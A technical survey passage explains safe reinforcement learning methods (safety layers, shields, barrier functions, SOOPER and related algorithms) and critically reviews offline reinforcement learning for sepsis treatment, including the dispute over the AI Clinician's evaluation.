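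They tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks, in which an agent had to steer a ball or a spaceship without leaving a bounded area. They first trained the sensitivity network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. With the layer in place, the agent then broke no limit in any of its ten runs per task, though this depended on the earlier episodes, which ran without the layer and could end in a breach. When they instead penalised the agent for going near the edge, a significant share of episodes ended in a breach at every width of penalty zone they tried. The safety layer also helped the agent learn. In the spaceship tasks, where every breach ended the episode, only the agent with the layer learned to reach its target.

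The layer checks only one step ahead, and a heavy object can't stop in one step. Dalal and colleagues therefore made the layer intervene 0.05 from the real boundary in a corridor of width 1.

### Shields computed from a formal model

A shield accounts for consequences further ahead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield before training from a safety rule written in formal logic and a simplified model of everything the surroundings might do. The computer treats these as a game between the agent and its surroundings, and finds all the states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the surroundings do. The shield then blocks any action that could lead out of those states.

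Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. If the agent opens it at 93 litres, as much as 6 litres may flow in before it can close the valve, bringing the tank to 99. If it opens the valve at 94 litres, the tank could reach 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. The tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve can be reopened, so the shield keeps an open valve open until the tank holds at least 4.

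The designers need to know the range of possible flows but not how likely each flow is. The agent learns for itself how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so the designers don't need to know that either. The game has 602 states, and the computer produced the shield in less than a second. A plant with dozens of interacting temperatures would need a far larger model or a cruder one. A cruder model has to allow for more possibilities, so its shield blocks more actions.

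In a grid world, a driving simulation, a video game and the water tank, the shielded agents never broke their safety rules and earned at least as much reward as the unshielded agents. In most cases they also learned faster.

### Control barrier functions

Control engineers often describe safety with a function h of the machine's state that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger. A control barrier function is such a function with a filter rule attached. In discrete time steps, the rule is

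h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state)

where γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. The machine may approach the edge, but it can use up at most a fraction γ of its remaining margin in each step. If h starts positive and the rule always holds, h never becomes negative.

In the safety-layer example, h can be the limit minus the cost, which is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. With γ = 1, the rule only requires the next cost to be at most 1, so the largest allowed action is again 0.15. With γ = 0.5, h has to stay at or above 0.15, so the next cost can be at most 0.85 and the action at most 0.075. A smaller γ makes the machine slow down earlier.

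The designers need a model of how actions change the state and a function for which some available action always satisfies the rule. Distance to danger is often not enough. A warehouse robot that drives at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. If it is driving at that speed towards stairs 1.5 metres away, it is still on the floor but can no longer avoid falling. A better choice for h is the distance minus the stopping distance, which is already −0.5 at that point. This function is easy to work out for a robot on wheels, but finding a valid one for a complicated machine can be the hardest part.

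### What a wrong model does to a filter

All these filters depend on a model, which can look accurate and still be useless for filtering. Luo and colleagues found that when networks were trained on data from the rule-based controller, their predictions often didn't depend on the proposed action. The controller had rarely varied the settings, so the networks could predict the past data well from the sensor readings alone. A filter using such a network would accept every action or reject every action for any given sensor readings.

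Luo and colleagues used tests based on expert knowledge to find the problem. For example, running two chillers (large refrigeration machines) at low load wastes energy, so the network should predict that switching one off saves energy. They fixed the problem by selecting the network's inputs by hand and training only on BCOOLER's own data, although the rule-based controller had produced about ten times as much. Dalal and colleagues similarly found that their network's predictions were more accurate when they collected data with one random action per episode than with a new action at every step, but the safety layer worked less well.

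A good model can also become outdated as dirt builds up in the equipment and sensors drift, so Luo and colleagues retrained theirs every day. Their networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, while a chiller had to stay on or off for two hours, so they left the number of running chillers to hand-written rules. The constraints can also omit a danger. The building managers could easily recognise a violation when they saw one, but could not list them all in advance.

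Alshiekh and colleagues accept that needing a model is the main downside of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable, because without one there is no way to tell which actions are safe in which state. Their guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. If water entered the tank at 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could make the tank overflow. Google's second check gives some protection against a faulty model, as long as the two sets of constraints don't have the same gap.

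### When the filter blocks everything

A filter may also reject every action available to the agent. If the machine in the safety-layer example already had a cost of 1.2, the action would have to be −0.1 or lower, which is impossible for a valve that can't go below zero. BCOOLER had this problem several times when its constraints contradicted each other, and it handed control back to the rule-based controller.

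This works if the older controller can handle the state the system is in when it takes over. Cooling plants have rules that engineers have used for years, but a new kind of robot may have nothing comparable. SOOPER falls back on a cautious policy that can itself be learned. A correctly computed shield avoids the problem by never letting the agent enter a state that has no safe action, provided the model is right.

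### A learner that relies on its filter

An agent that never experiences the results of its bad actions may not learn to avoid them. Suppose the water-tank agent tries to open the valve at 95 litres, the shield keeps it closed, and the agent credits the good result to "open". It may then keep choosing "open" at 95 litres, which does no harm until someone removes the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that, with this way of assigning rewards, the shield has to stay in place after training.

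The alternative is to penalise the agent whenever the shield corrects it, so that it can learn which actions are unsafe without taking them. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still include unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in this case too. In one of the grid-world tests, penalised agents also settled on a longer route than the best shielded agent trained without penalties.

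Dalal and colleagues saw signs that an agent can learn from a safety layer's corrections. In recordings of one spaceship task, the layer corrected the agent less often as training continued, because the agent had begun to steer away from the walls by itself. The layer was still active in those episodes, so they don't show how the agent would have behaved without it.

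## SOOPER: exploring with a cautious policy to fall back on

When BCOOLER's constraints contradicted each other, the old rule-based controller took over the cooling plant. SOOPER, from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), is a learning algorithm built around this kind of handover. It starts with a fallback policy that is safe but performs poorly. The agent may explore as long as the fallback could still take over and finish the episode within the cost limit.

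The fallback can come from recorded data or from a simulator that only roughly matches the real machine. Starting with this policy, the agent repeats three steps:

1. It runs an episode in the real world, with the fallback ready to take over, and records what happens.
2. It updates a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, along with σ, the model's epistemic uncertainty about each prediction.
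3. It trains a new exploring policy inside the model, where mistakes do no damage.

The task is the constrained problem from Safety Gym, with a limit d on the expected cost.

### The switching rule

Before each real action, the agent adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost. The estimate assumes the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback for the rest of the episode. If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the fallback takes over and, in the safety proof, keeps control until the episode ends.

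Suppose the limit on total cost is 25 and a warehouse robot has accumulated 10 so far. It proposes a step into a shortcut, and the model predicts that this step followed by the fallback policy would add another 12. The total is 22, so the robot explores. If uncertainty about the shortcut raises the estimate from 12 to 16, the total is 26 and the fallback policy takes over.

With a discount factor γ, the condition for exploring at step t is

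(cost so far) + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d

where Q(s, a) is the pessimistic estimate for action a in state s, and the cost so far is discounted too.

The agent can check one action at a time because each successful check ensures that it can still switch to the fallback policy and keep the expected cost within the limit. If the next check fails, the fallback finishes the episode at an expected cost that the previous check already included. Bad luck can still push a single episode above its expected cost, so the guarantee holds only on average, as in the warehouse example.

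The robot has more room to explore when it has accumulated little cost early in an episode. If its cost so far were 2 instead of 10, even the estimate of 16 would bring the total to only 18, so the robot could visit places that the fallback would avoid.

### Turning uncertainty into cost

The safest estimate of future cost would come from the worst model that fits the data. Wendl and colleagues count a model as plausible if its predictions stay within βσ of the average prediction for every state and action. No practical method can search all such models, so they simulate only the average one and add a penalty to the cost of each step:

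c(s, a) + λ‖σ(s, a)‖

Here ‖σ‖ combines the uncertainty about all the variables in the next state, and λ sets how much that uncertainty counts. Suppose the robot would need 20 more steps under the fallback, with a predicted cost of 0.6 each, or 12 in total. With an uncertainty of 0.1 per step and λ = 2, the penalty adds 20 × 2 × 0.1 = 4, which gives the estimate of 16. If later visits halve the uncertainty, the estimate falls to 14 and the total to 24, so the robot may enter the short cut.

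Wendl and colleagues prove that the penalised estimate is at least as high as the worst plausible cost when

λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n)β/ν

C is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a bound on the kernel, n is the number of state variables, and ν is the standard deviation of the noise. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and ν = 0.1, the weight is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.0001 at every step would then add about 59 to the discounted cost, more than twice the limit of 25, so the robot would never explore.

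In practice, λ needs tuning. On a simulated task where a cart has to swing up a pole, larger values of λ kept the agent within its limit more reliably but earned less reward.

### Learning to do without the fallback

The exploring policy trains inside the model without a cost limit, but a simulated episode ends as soon as the agent picks an action that would trigger the fallback in the real world. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the fallback would have earned from that point.

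Suppose a direct route would earn 15 if nothing interrupted it. In the real warehouse, the fallback would take over after the robot had earned 3, then earn another 5. Because the simulated episode ends at the switch, the direct route scores 3 + 5 = 8. A slightly wider route that never triggers the fallback scores 12, so the robot learns that one. If simulated episodes continued past the switch, the direct route would score 15, so the robot would choose it and the fallback would keep taking over.

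Wendl and colleagues tested this by removing the early endings. On the cart task and a simulated race car, the agent's costs stayed high without the early endings, but with them its costs fell and it used the fallback less and less. The early endings therefore make the learner rely less on its filter, although the safety guarantee still depends on keeping the switching rule.

The early endings also give the agent an ordinary reward to maximise, so it doesn't need a Lagrange multiplier. When Wendl and colleagues instead combined the switching rule with a standard algorithm for constrained problems, the agent stayed safe but learned more slowly and earned less reward.

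### Why the agent seeks out uncertainty

The exploring policy also earns a bonus for visiting states where σ is high, so the same uncertainty is rewarded in the simulation but penalized in the real world. The agent needs the bonus because the best policy may fail the safety check at first only because its route is unfamiliar. Collecting data near the edge of the familiar region lowers σ there, so more policies can pass the check.

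ActSafe, an earlier algorithm that As and others published in 2025, first explores without regard to the task's reward, then stops exploring and optimises the reward. Its guarantee covers the quality of the final policy, but the agent may perform very badly until then.

SOOPER explores while performing the task, which let Wendl and colleagues bound its regret over all N episodes. The bound grows in proportion to Γ^(7/2)·√N, where Γ measures how much a model with the chosen kernel could learn from the data. If Γ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would double the bound on total regret and halve the bound on average regret per episode. But Γ usually grows with the data, and unless it grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of N, the bound does not show that average regret shrinks.

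### What the safety theorem assumes

If the theorem's assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is at or below the limit in every training episode. Engineers can check some of these assumptions better than others.

| Assumption | What it means | Can engineers check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Random disturbances are independent and follow the same bell curve at every step | Partly, from prediction errors in recorded data |
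| Bounded complexity | The machine's dynamics have an RKHS norm below a known B, and the dynamics, reward and cost change no faster than known rates | Not from data, which give only lower limits |
| Calibrated model | The true dynamics lie within βσ of the average prediction everywhere and in every episode | Only where the agent has data |
| Safe fallback | From the usual starting states, the fallback meets the limit under every model that was plausible at the start | Partly, by running it and measuring its average cost |

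The noise assumption seems the least worrying. Wendl and colleagues added uniform random noise of up to 0.25 to the agent's actions, which range from −1 to 1, although they had trained the fallback policy without it. SOOPER still met its limits on all five simulated tasks.

The bound B is the same disputed number that SafeOpt needs. If it is set too low, the agent may be overconfident about places it has never visited.

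The safety guarantee doesn't require the fallback to work in every state. If the fallback would handle a wet floor badly, a calibrated model estimates a high cost for using it there, and the switching rule keeps the explorer away. But if the model confidently predicts that a wet floor is dry, the rule lets the robot drive onto it, where the fallback can't help.

In all their experiments, Wendl and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, which can handle far more data and more complicated machines. They used the standard deviation of the networks' predictions as σ and found it reliable in practice. No proof shows that such an ensemble is calibrated, so the theorem explains why the design should work but doesn't guarantee that the system they tested is safe.

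### Simulated robots and a real race car

The five simulated tasks included the cart with a pole, a walking humanoid and a Safety Gym robot. Wendl and colleagues trained each fallback in a simulator that differed from the test environment. For the race car, the training simulator did not model how the tyres interact with the ground.

The experiments compared SOOPER with three algorithms that started from the same policies. SAILR also has a backup policy and ends episodes when it intervenes. CRPO and a primal-dual method, which works like the Lagrangian method, are common ways to solve constrained problems but don't guarantee safety during training. Each algorithm was trained five times per task. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on every task, and its final reward matched or beat that of every other algorithm that met the limit. Each cost measurement was an average over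 128 episodes, so individual episodes may have exceeded the limit.

SOOPER also worked when the agent saw the cart only through small greyscale images, and when the fallback policy was learned from two million recorded steps of a Safety Gym robot.

The fallback can also speed up learning by giving the exploring policy a starting point. In one test, the robot had to reach a goal half as wide as the one its fallback had trained on. Agents whose exploring policy started from scratch did not learn the task within 200 episodes. An agent with a pre-trained exploring policy and a fallback that only braked stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

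The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller made 60 decisions a second, and delays in both the steering and the position measurements made the task harder. Starting from a fallback trained in simulation, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback's reward and met the cost limit throughout training in all five repetitions. It also improved safely on a fallback trained on about ten minutes of real driving data. These results are encouraging for a fast machine, but they come from a single small car on a simple course.

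The car's cost depended on its kinetic energy when it hit a tyre, so hard crashes counted more than light touches. The car could therefore meet the limit without avoiding every collision. Each run was also split into episodes with a reset in between, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets to future work.

### Requiring safety under every sampled model

SOOPER's penalty can make it more cautious than necessary. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a May 2026 paper by a team that includes four of SOOPER's developers, replaces the penalty with a finite set of sampled models. A policy may run only if its expected cost is below a slightly lowered limit in every model.

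Suppose the limit is 25, the safety margin is 2, and five sampled models predict costs of 15, 18, 20, 22 and 26 for a policy. The average is only 20.2, but the policy fails because one prediction is above 23, the limit minus the margin. The whole policy has to pass this test before the episode starts, whereas SOOPER checks each action and can switch to the cautious policy partway through.

The theorem requires enough samples that at least one is probably close to the real machine. If each sample has a probability p of being close enough, the number M must satisfy

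M ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − p), where p = exp(−n(B²/2 + φ))

Here n is again the number of state variables, B is the norm bound, and a closer match requires a larger φ. With B = 2, φ = 1 and δ = 0.05, one state variable requires 59 samples. Four variables, enough to describe a cart and its pole, require about 490,000. The experiments with Gaussian processes used 30 samples, and those with neural networks used 5.

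To drive exploration, the method requires each policy to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty, rather than adding a bonus to the reward. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets this requirement, the agent runs it unchanged. Exploration ends when no safe policy can meet the requirement any more. On a pendulum swing-up task, this approach found a good policy faster than versions of ActSafe that explored for the first three or five episodes.

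With Gaussian processes, the agent stayed within its limit on the pendulum and cart tasks, while a version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both. These main results used a new random prediction at every simulated step, which the proof doesn't cover. A version closer to the proof earned similar rewards and also had no violations.

In tests with neural networks on simulated robots, the method stayed safe and earned more reward than SOOPER. It also improved on its starting policy on the real race car while staying within a cost limit of 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres. The team calls the neural-network version a heuristic that its theorems don't cover.

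### A cheaper method for small maps

The computation a Gaussian process needs grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as much work. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) avoid this in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* by using a simpler estimate, a weighted average of nearby measurements. Each new measurement changes only a few running totals, so an update takes the same time however much data the agent already has.

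CoLSAFE-MDP works on a finite map where the agent knows how it moves but not which squares are safe. It starts from a few safe squares and, like LoSBO, uses a known Lipschitz constant to work out which nearby squares are safe. The agent enters a new square only if it can return to its earlier safe region. With high probability, it never enters an unsafe square, which is a stronger guarantee than SOOPER's limit on average cost.

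Murali and colleagues tested CoLSAFE-MDP in simulation on real elevation data from Mars, counting slopes steeper than 29 degrees as unsafe. Exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 seconds for an earlier Gaussian-process method, and the final policy earned an average reward of 0.981, compared with 0.567 for the earlier method. CoLSAFE-MDP entered no unsafe squares and the earlier method entered one, a difference too small to show which is safer.

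They also report 1,979 certified safe states, compared with 674 for the earlier method. But the map has only 40 × 40 = 1,600 squares, about a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 can't be a count of safe squares.

Murali and colleagues acknowledge that the method saves computation but needs more measurements. That may suit a rover with a weak processor, but it is less suitable for a machine when each measurement is slow or risky. The method also doesn't apply to a race car with continuous states and unknown dynamics.

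### Never leaving a known safe region

SOOPER gradually expands the region it can explore. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) instead keep all learning inside a region that is already safe. They start with a behaviour policy that they assume never leaves this region. The policy doesn't have to perform well, but it has to vary its actions enough for the agent to learn which ones work best. It can be a hand-designed controller with some randomness, or a network that imitates recorded safe behaviour.

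The algorithm first learns the value Q of each action, with a penalty for straying from the behaviour policy, and then derives a new policy from those values. When there is a finite list of actions, the new policy picks each action with a probability proportional to

(probability under the behaviour policy) × exp(Q/λ)

where λ now sets how closely the new policy follows the old one. Suppose the behaviour policy brakes half the time, coasts half the time and never accelerates, and Q/λ is 1 for braking, 2 for coasting and 10 for accelerating. The new policy brakes 27% of the time and coasts 73% of the time. It still never accelerates, because the high value is multiplied by zero.

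This prevents the agent from choosing an action it has never tried because it overestimates the action's value, but it also rules out any good action that the behaviour policy never takes. Lim and colleagues report safer behaviour than existing methods, with similar or better performance.

The method's safety depends on the behaviour policy staying in the safe region, an assumption that Lim and colleagues call mainly conceptual. For continuous actions, they add Gaussian noise, which can produce any allowed action, including a dangerous one. A network trained on recordings of safe behaviour can also leave the region when it acts, so they use such a network only to learn from existing data. In practice, they accept a small probability of visiting unsafe states.

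## Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records

Lim and colleagues let their agent practise only in situations that an existing safe policy reaches. In intensive care, doctors can't allow a learning agent even that much practice on patients. With offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from records of what doctors did, but it can't try anything new or check its conclusions. Training this way harms nobody, but the final policy may contain mistakes that no trial has exposed.

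Sepsis treatment is a much-debated medical example. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give intravenous fluids to raise the patient's blood pressure and, if that isn't enough, vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels). According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of patients with septic shock, the most severe form, die in hospital, and the right balance between fluids and vasopressors is still debated.

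### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, presented a system that learned this balance from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a teaching hospital. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and defined the problem like this:

- State: one of 750 groups of similar patients, based on 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
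- Action: one of 25 treatments, combining five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor.
- Reward: +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

The researchers used the records to estimate how likely each treatment was to move a patient from one state to another, then calculated the policy with the highest expected reward. They built 500 such models with different groupings of patients and kept the one whose policy had the highest lower confidence bound on its value.

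They tested this policy on the records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. Its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones had the lowest death rate. The university's press release was titled *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

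### Advice based on six patients

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the system from its published code and looked for unusual advice. In one state, which occurred 632 times in the records, most of the patients' measurements were close to normal. Doctors most often gave 30 millilitres of fluid and no vasopressor, which they did 161 times. The system recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor, a combination that doctors had chosen only six times.

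All six of those patients survived, compared with 148 of the 161 (92%) who received the common treatment. This is only weak evidence that the rare treatment is better, because all six would survive about 60% of the time even if the two treatments were equally good.

One patient in this state was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had greatly reduced or stopped both treatments, and later gave her drugs to remove excess fluid. The system would have restarted both treatments at larger doses. Ji and colleagues think this would probably have increased the risk of fluid in her lungs.

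They found the same pattern elsewhere. In the 100 patient states where the recommended treatment was rarest, doctors had chosen it an average of 6.4 times per state, compared with 154.5 times for the most common treatment. The most common treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the system recommended a vasopressor in 87.

Komorowski and colleagues had addressed rare treatments a year earlier in a reply to other critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They say they restricted the system to decisions doctors made fairly often. Doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and no more than 5% of the time in the other 237. Ji and colleagues report that the restriction removed only treatments recorded fewer than five times in a state, so a treatment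 with six cases was allowed.

### Why the highest score is often an overestimate

An agent that picks the treatment with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) shows that this happens even with a single decision and unbiased estimates.

Suppose 25 treatments all have a true value of 0, and each recorded result is off by random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Doctors have tried 24 of the treatments 100 times each and the last one only once. The averages for the common treatments have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the highest will typically be about 0.2. The rare treatment's single result has a 42% chance of being higher than that, and when it is, it averages about 0.9. The agent then picks the rare treatment and expects it to help, although its true value is 0.

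An agent that could act would try the rare treatment again, get worse results and lower its estimate, which is why optimism can work in a game or a simulator. With fixed data, nothing corrects the mistake. It also spreads, because the estimated value of a state depends on the action with the highest estimated value in the next state, so one overestimate inflates the value of every state that leads to it.

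The error can also make an agent recommend too little treatment. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found that policies learned from sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. The records contained almost no untreated patients who were equally sick, so the algorithm estimated that minimal treatment, though rarely tried, might be better.

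### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

The remedy is pessimism. Before comparing treatments, the agent subtracts a multiple of its uncertainty from each estimate. Suppose treatment A has an estimated survival rate of 0.70 with an uncertainty of 0.01, and treatment B has 0.90 with an uncertainty of 0.20. With a penalty factor of 2, the scores are:

A: 0.70 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.68

B: 0.90 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.50

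The agent picks A. It would pick B only if the penalty factor were below about 1.05.

The same penalty would have changed the advice based on six patients. The standard error of a survival rate from n patients is at most 0.5/√n, which is about 0.20 for six patients and 0.04 for 161. Subtracting twice this bound lowers the rare treatment's score from 1.00 to 0.59 and the common treatment's from 0.92 to 0.84, so the common treatment now has the higher score.

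MOPO, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies this idea to an agent that trains inside a learned model. It replaces the predicted reward r for each simulated step with

r − λu

where u is an estimate of the model's error, taken from an ensemble, and λ is the penalty factor. If λ is 2, a simulated plan of ten steps loses 0.2 in total when u is 0.01 at each step, but 4 when u is 0.2. The agent therefore prefers plans that stay where the model has plenty of data. SOOPER's penalty works similarly but adds to the cost instead of subtracting from the reward.

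Conservative Q-learning, published by Kumar and colleagues the same year, doesn't need a separate estimate of uncertainty. While the agent learns its values, an extra term lowers the values of actions it favours more than the data do and raises the values of actions it favours less. In a common version, the downward push on each action is proportional to

(probability under the current values) − (share of the data)

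The probability here is proportional to the exponential of the action's value. Suppose doctors chose treatment A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time. If the agent's value for A is 0.70 and its value for B is 0.90, it would choose B 55% of the time. The extra term pushes B's value down in proportion to 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 and pushes A's up by the same amount. Ordinary learning pulls both values back towards the recorded results, and the weight of the extra term determines where they settle.

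Researchers have also applied pessimism to learned reward functions and, in proofs about agents that defer to a mentor, to all computable models of the world.

### What the theorem on pessimism proves

Jin and colleagues prove that pessimism limits how much an agent can lose by learning from fixed data. Their algorithm works backwards from the last decision and subtracts a penalty Γ from every estimated value. The proof requires Γ to be at least as large as the estimation error for every state and action, with high probability.

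For a single decision, the proof takes one line. Let v be the true value of a treatment and v̂ its estimated value, and suppose the agent picks treatment p when the best one is b. Then

v(p) ≥ v̂(p) − Γ(p) ≥ v̂(b) − Γ(b) ≥ v(b) − 2Γ(b)

The two outer steps hold because no estimate is off by more than its penalty, and the middle step holds because p had the highest penalised score. The agent therefore loses at most 2Γ(b). In the example above, the penalties are 0.02 for A and 0.40 for B. If A is the better treatment, the agent chose correctly. If B is better, its true survival rate could be as high as 1, while A's could be as low as 0.68, so choosing A could lower the survival rate by up to 0.32.

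With several decisions, the bound adds up these losses along the path that the best policy would take:

loss ≤ 2 × (expected sum of Γ along the best policy's path)

Bad treatments with little data don't appear in this bound. The doctors' records don't have to cover every treatment, only the good ones.

Jin and colleagues then show that, when rewards and state changes depend linearly on a known list of features, no other method can guarantee a much smaller loss from the same data, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and decisions. The learned policy may still be far from the best possible treatment. If doctors never used that treatment, Γ is large along its path, and no method can reliably find it.

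The proof also requires a large penalty. Its multiplier is c·dH·√ln(2dHK/ξ) for d features, H decisions per patient, K patients, a failure probability of ξ and an unspecified constant c. With 10 features, 20 decisions, 17,000 patients and a failure probability of 5%, this is about 870c. As with SafeOpt and SOOPER, practical systems use a smaller, hand-tuned multiplier that the proof doesn't cover.

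Another assumption, which is harder to meet in a hospital, is that given the recorded state and treatment, what happens next doesn't depend on anything else that influenced the doctor's choice. Suppose a doctor gives a high dose because a patient looks much worse than the measurements suggest. If the patient dies, the records make the high dose look harmful. Pessimism doesn't remove this confounding. More records of the same kind would shrink the penalty and make the agent more confident in a biased estimate.

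### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

Before doctors try a learned policy, they want to know how well it would work. Estimating this from decisions made under a different policy is called off-policy evaluation. A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. The weight of a patient is the product, over all decisions, of

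(probability under the new policy) / (probability under the doctors' policy)

Suppose doctors give a high dose 20% of the time and a low dose 80% of the time, and the new policy always gives the high dose. Patients who received the low dose get a weight of 0, and each patient who received the high dose gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. With 1,000 patients and one decision each, about 200 patients received the high dose, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. With three decisions each, only about 8 patients received the high dose every time, and each has a weight of 125. With 13 decisions each, almost certainly no patient received the high dose every time.

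The estimate therefore becomes unreliable where the new policy departs from the doctors' practice, as a better policy would have to do. Gottesman and colleagues measured this for a learned sepsis policy using 3,855 test patients. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero. Those patients were also unusual, staying for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for all patients. Even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment, only 167 patients had a weight above zero.

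Researchers can instead simulate the policy in a model learned from the records. This gives steadier estimates, but they can be far too optimistic. In the tests by Gottesman and colleagues, a policy under which every patient survived a stay of average length would have scored about 50. The simulated estimate for the learned policy was about 70, so the model predicted no deaths and much shorter stays. Some methods combine simulation with importance sampling, but some of this optimism remains in their estimates.

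### The dispute over the AI Clinician's score

Komorowski and colleagues used a version of importance sampling to get their figure of 84.5. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the 500 models, a policy of never giving either drug also scored higher than the doctors. They argued that a method that produces this result can't be trusted to rank the learned policy either. The method also gives little weight to patients whom the doctors treated differently from the policy, so a policy can score higher by differing from the doctors in difficult cases, where deaths would otherwise lower its score.

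Komorowski and colleagues replied that a no-drug policy can be scored only on patients who received no drugs, and those patients are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician doesn't benefit from this bias, because it gives more vasopressors than the doctors do. They added that when the AI Clinician and the doctors differ, the data provide little evidence about which was right.

This reply explains the no-drug result but doesn't show that the AI Clinician's score of 84.5 is reliable. That score also depends mainly on patients whose doctors happened to treat them as the AI Clinician would have. The 25 patients in the earlier test were an unusual group even though the policy tested there did use drugs. Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician co-authored the paper reporting that test.

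The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the advice is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues plotted death rates against the difference between actual and recommended doses, and found the lowest rates where the two matched. But they got a similar curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never gave drugs. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so death rates rise with the difference between actual doses and almost any set of mostly low recommendations.

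Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the system, and described a patient for whom their version recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. This criticism is less convincing because they used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. Komorowski and colleagues object that a single case from another model proves nothing about theirs, and that the patient's doctors had barely raised the vasopressor dose for more than ten hours.

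### Patients who leave intensive care too soon

To show that their model was realistic, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million stays under the doctors' policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records, and the average stay lasted 14.51 blocks, compared with 14.42.

Ji and colleagues found a serious error that these averages did not show. When they simulated the learned policy, patients were still on a vasopressor at the end of 52.8% of the stays they survived, compared with 4.9% in the records. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and monitor them before they leave intensive care.

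Part of the cause was how the developers prepared the data. They cut off long stays after 20 blocks and attached the patient's eventual outcome at that point. A patient who was critically ill and on strong drugs at the cut-off, but recovered months later, seemed to have gone straight from the drugs to recovery. The four-hour blocks caused a similar problem, because a patient could receive a vasopressor early in a block and be stable by the end of it.

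Grouping patients into states differently can also change the recommended treatments. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 groups five times, each time from a different random start. The policies from the last four runs agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatments.

Ji and colleagues found the discharge problem by reading medical records alongside simulated stays. One patient had died of lung cancer and pneumonia, but all five simulations predicted that he would survive with a different dose of fluids and vasopressors. The model had no information about the tumour. Checks like these can reveal mistakes that don't show up in a single score, though they can't prove that a policy is safe.

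Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their system was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device that recommends drug doses directly to patients, and that it needed prospective testing before any clinical use.

### The timing of vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied a narrower problem. Patients with septic shock usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors may later add a second drug, vasopressin. The agent decided every hour whether to start vasopressin, and its reward combined survival with short-term measures such as blood pressure. These choices addressed two of Jeter's complaints about the AI Clinician, that it used four-hour blocks and that it rewarded only long-term survival.

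Researchers trained the agent on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals, then tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. In the larger group, the learned rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. The rule would also have started the drug at a lower norepinephrine dose, with a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 for doctors.

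The rule scored better than the doctors under importance sampling, and treatment that matched it was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital. But the association weakened when Kalimouttou and colleagues changed the analysis. An odds ratio below 1 favours the rule, and a range that includes 1 is compatible with no benefit.

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
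| Main analysis, 10,217 patients | 0.81 | 0.73–0.91 |
| Pittsburgh patients, adjusted for hospital and unit | 0.87 | 0.75–1.01 |
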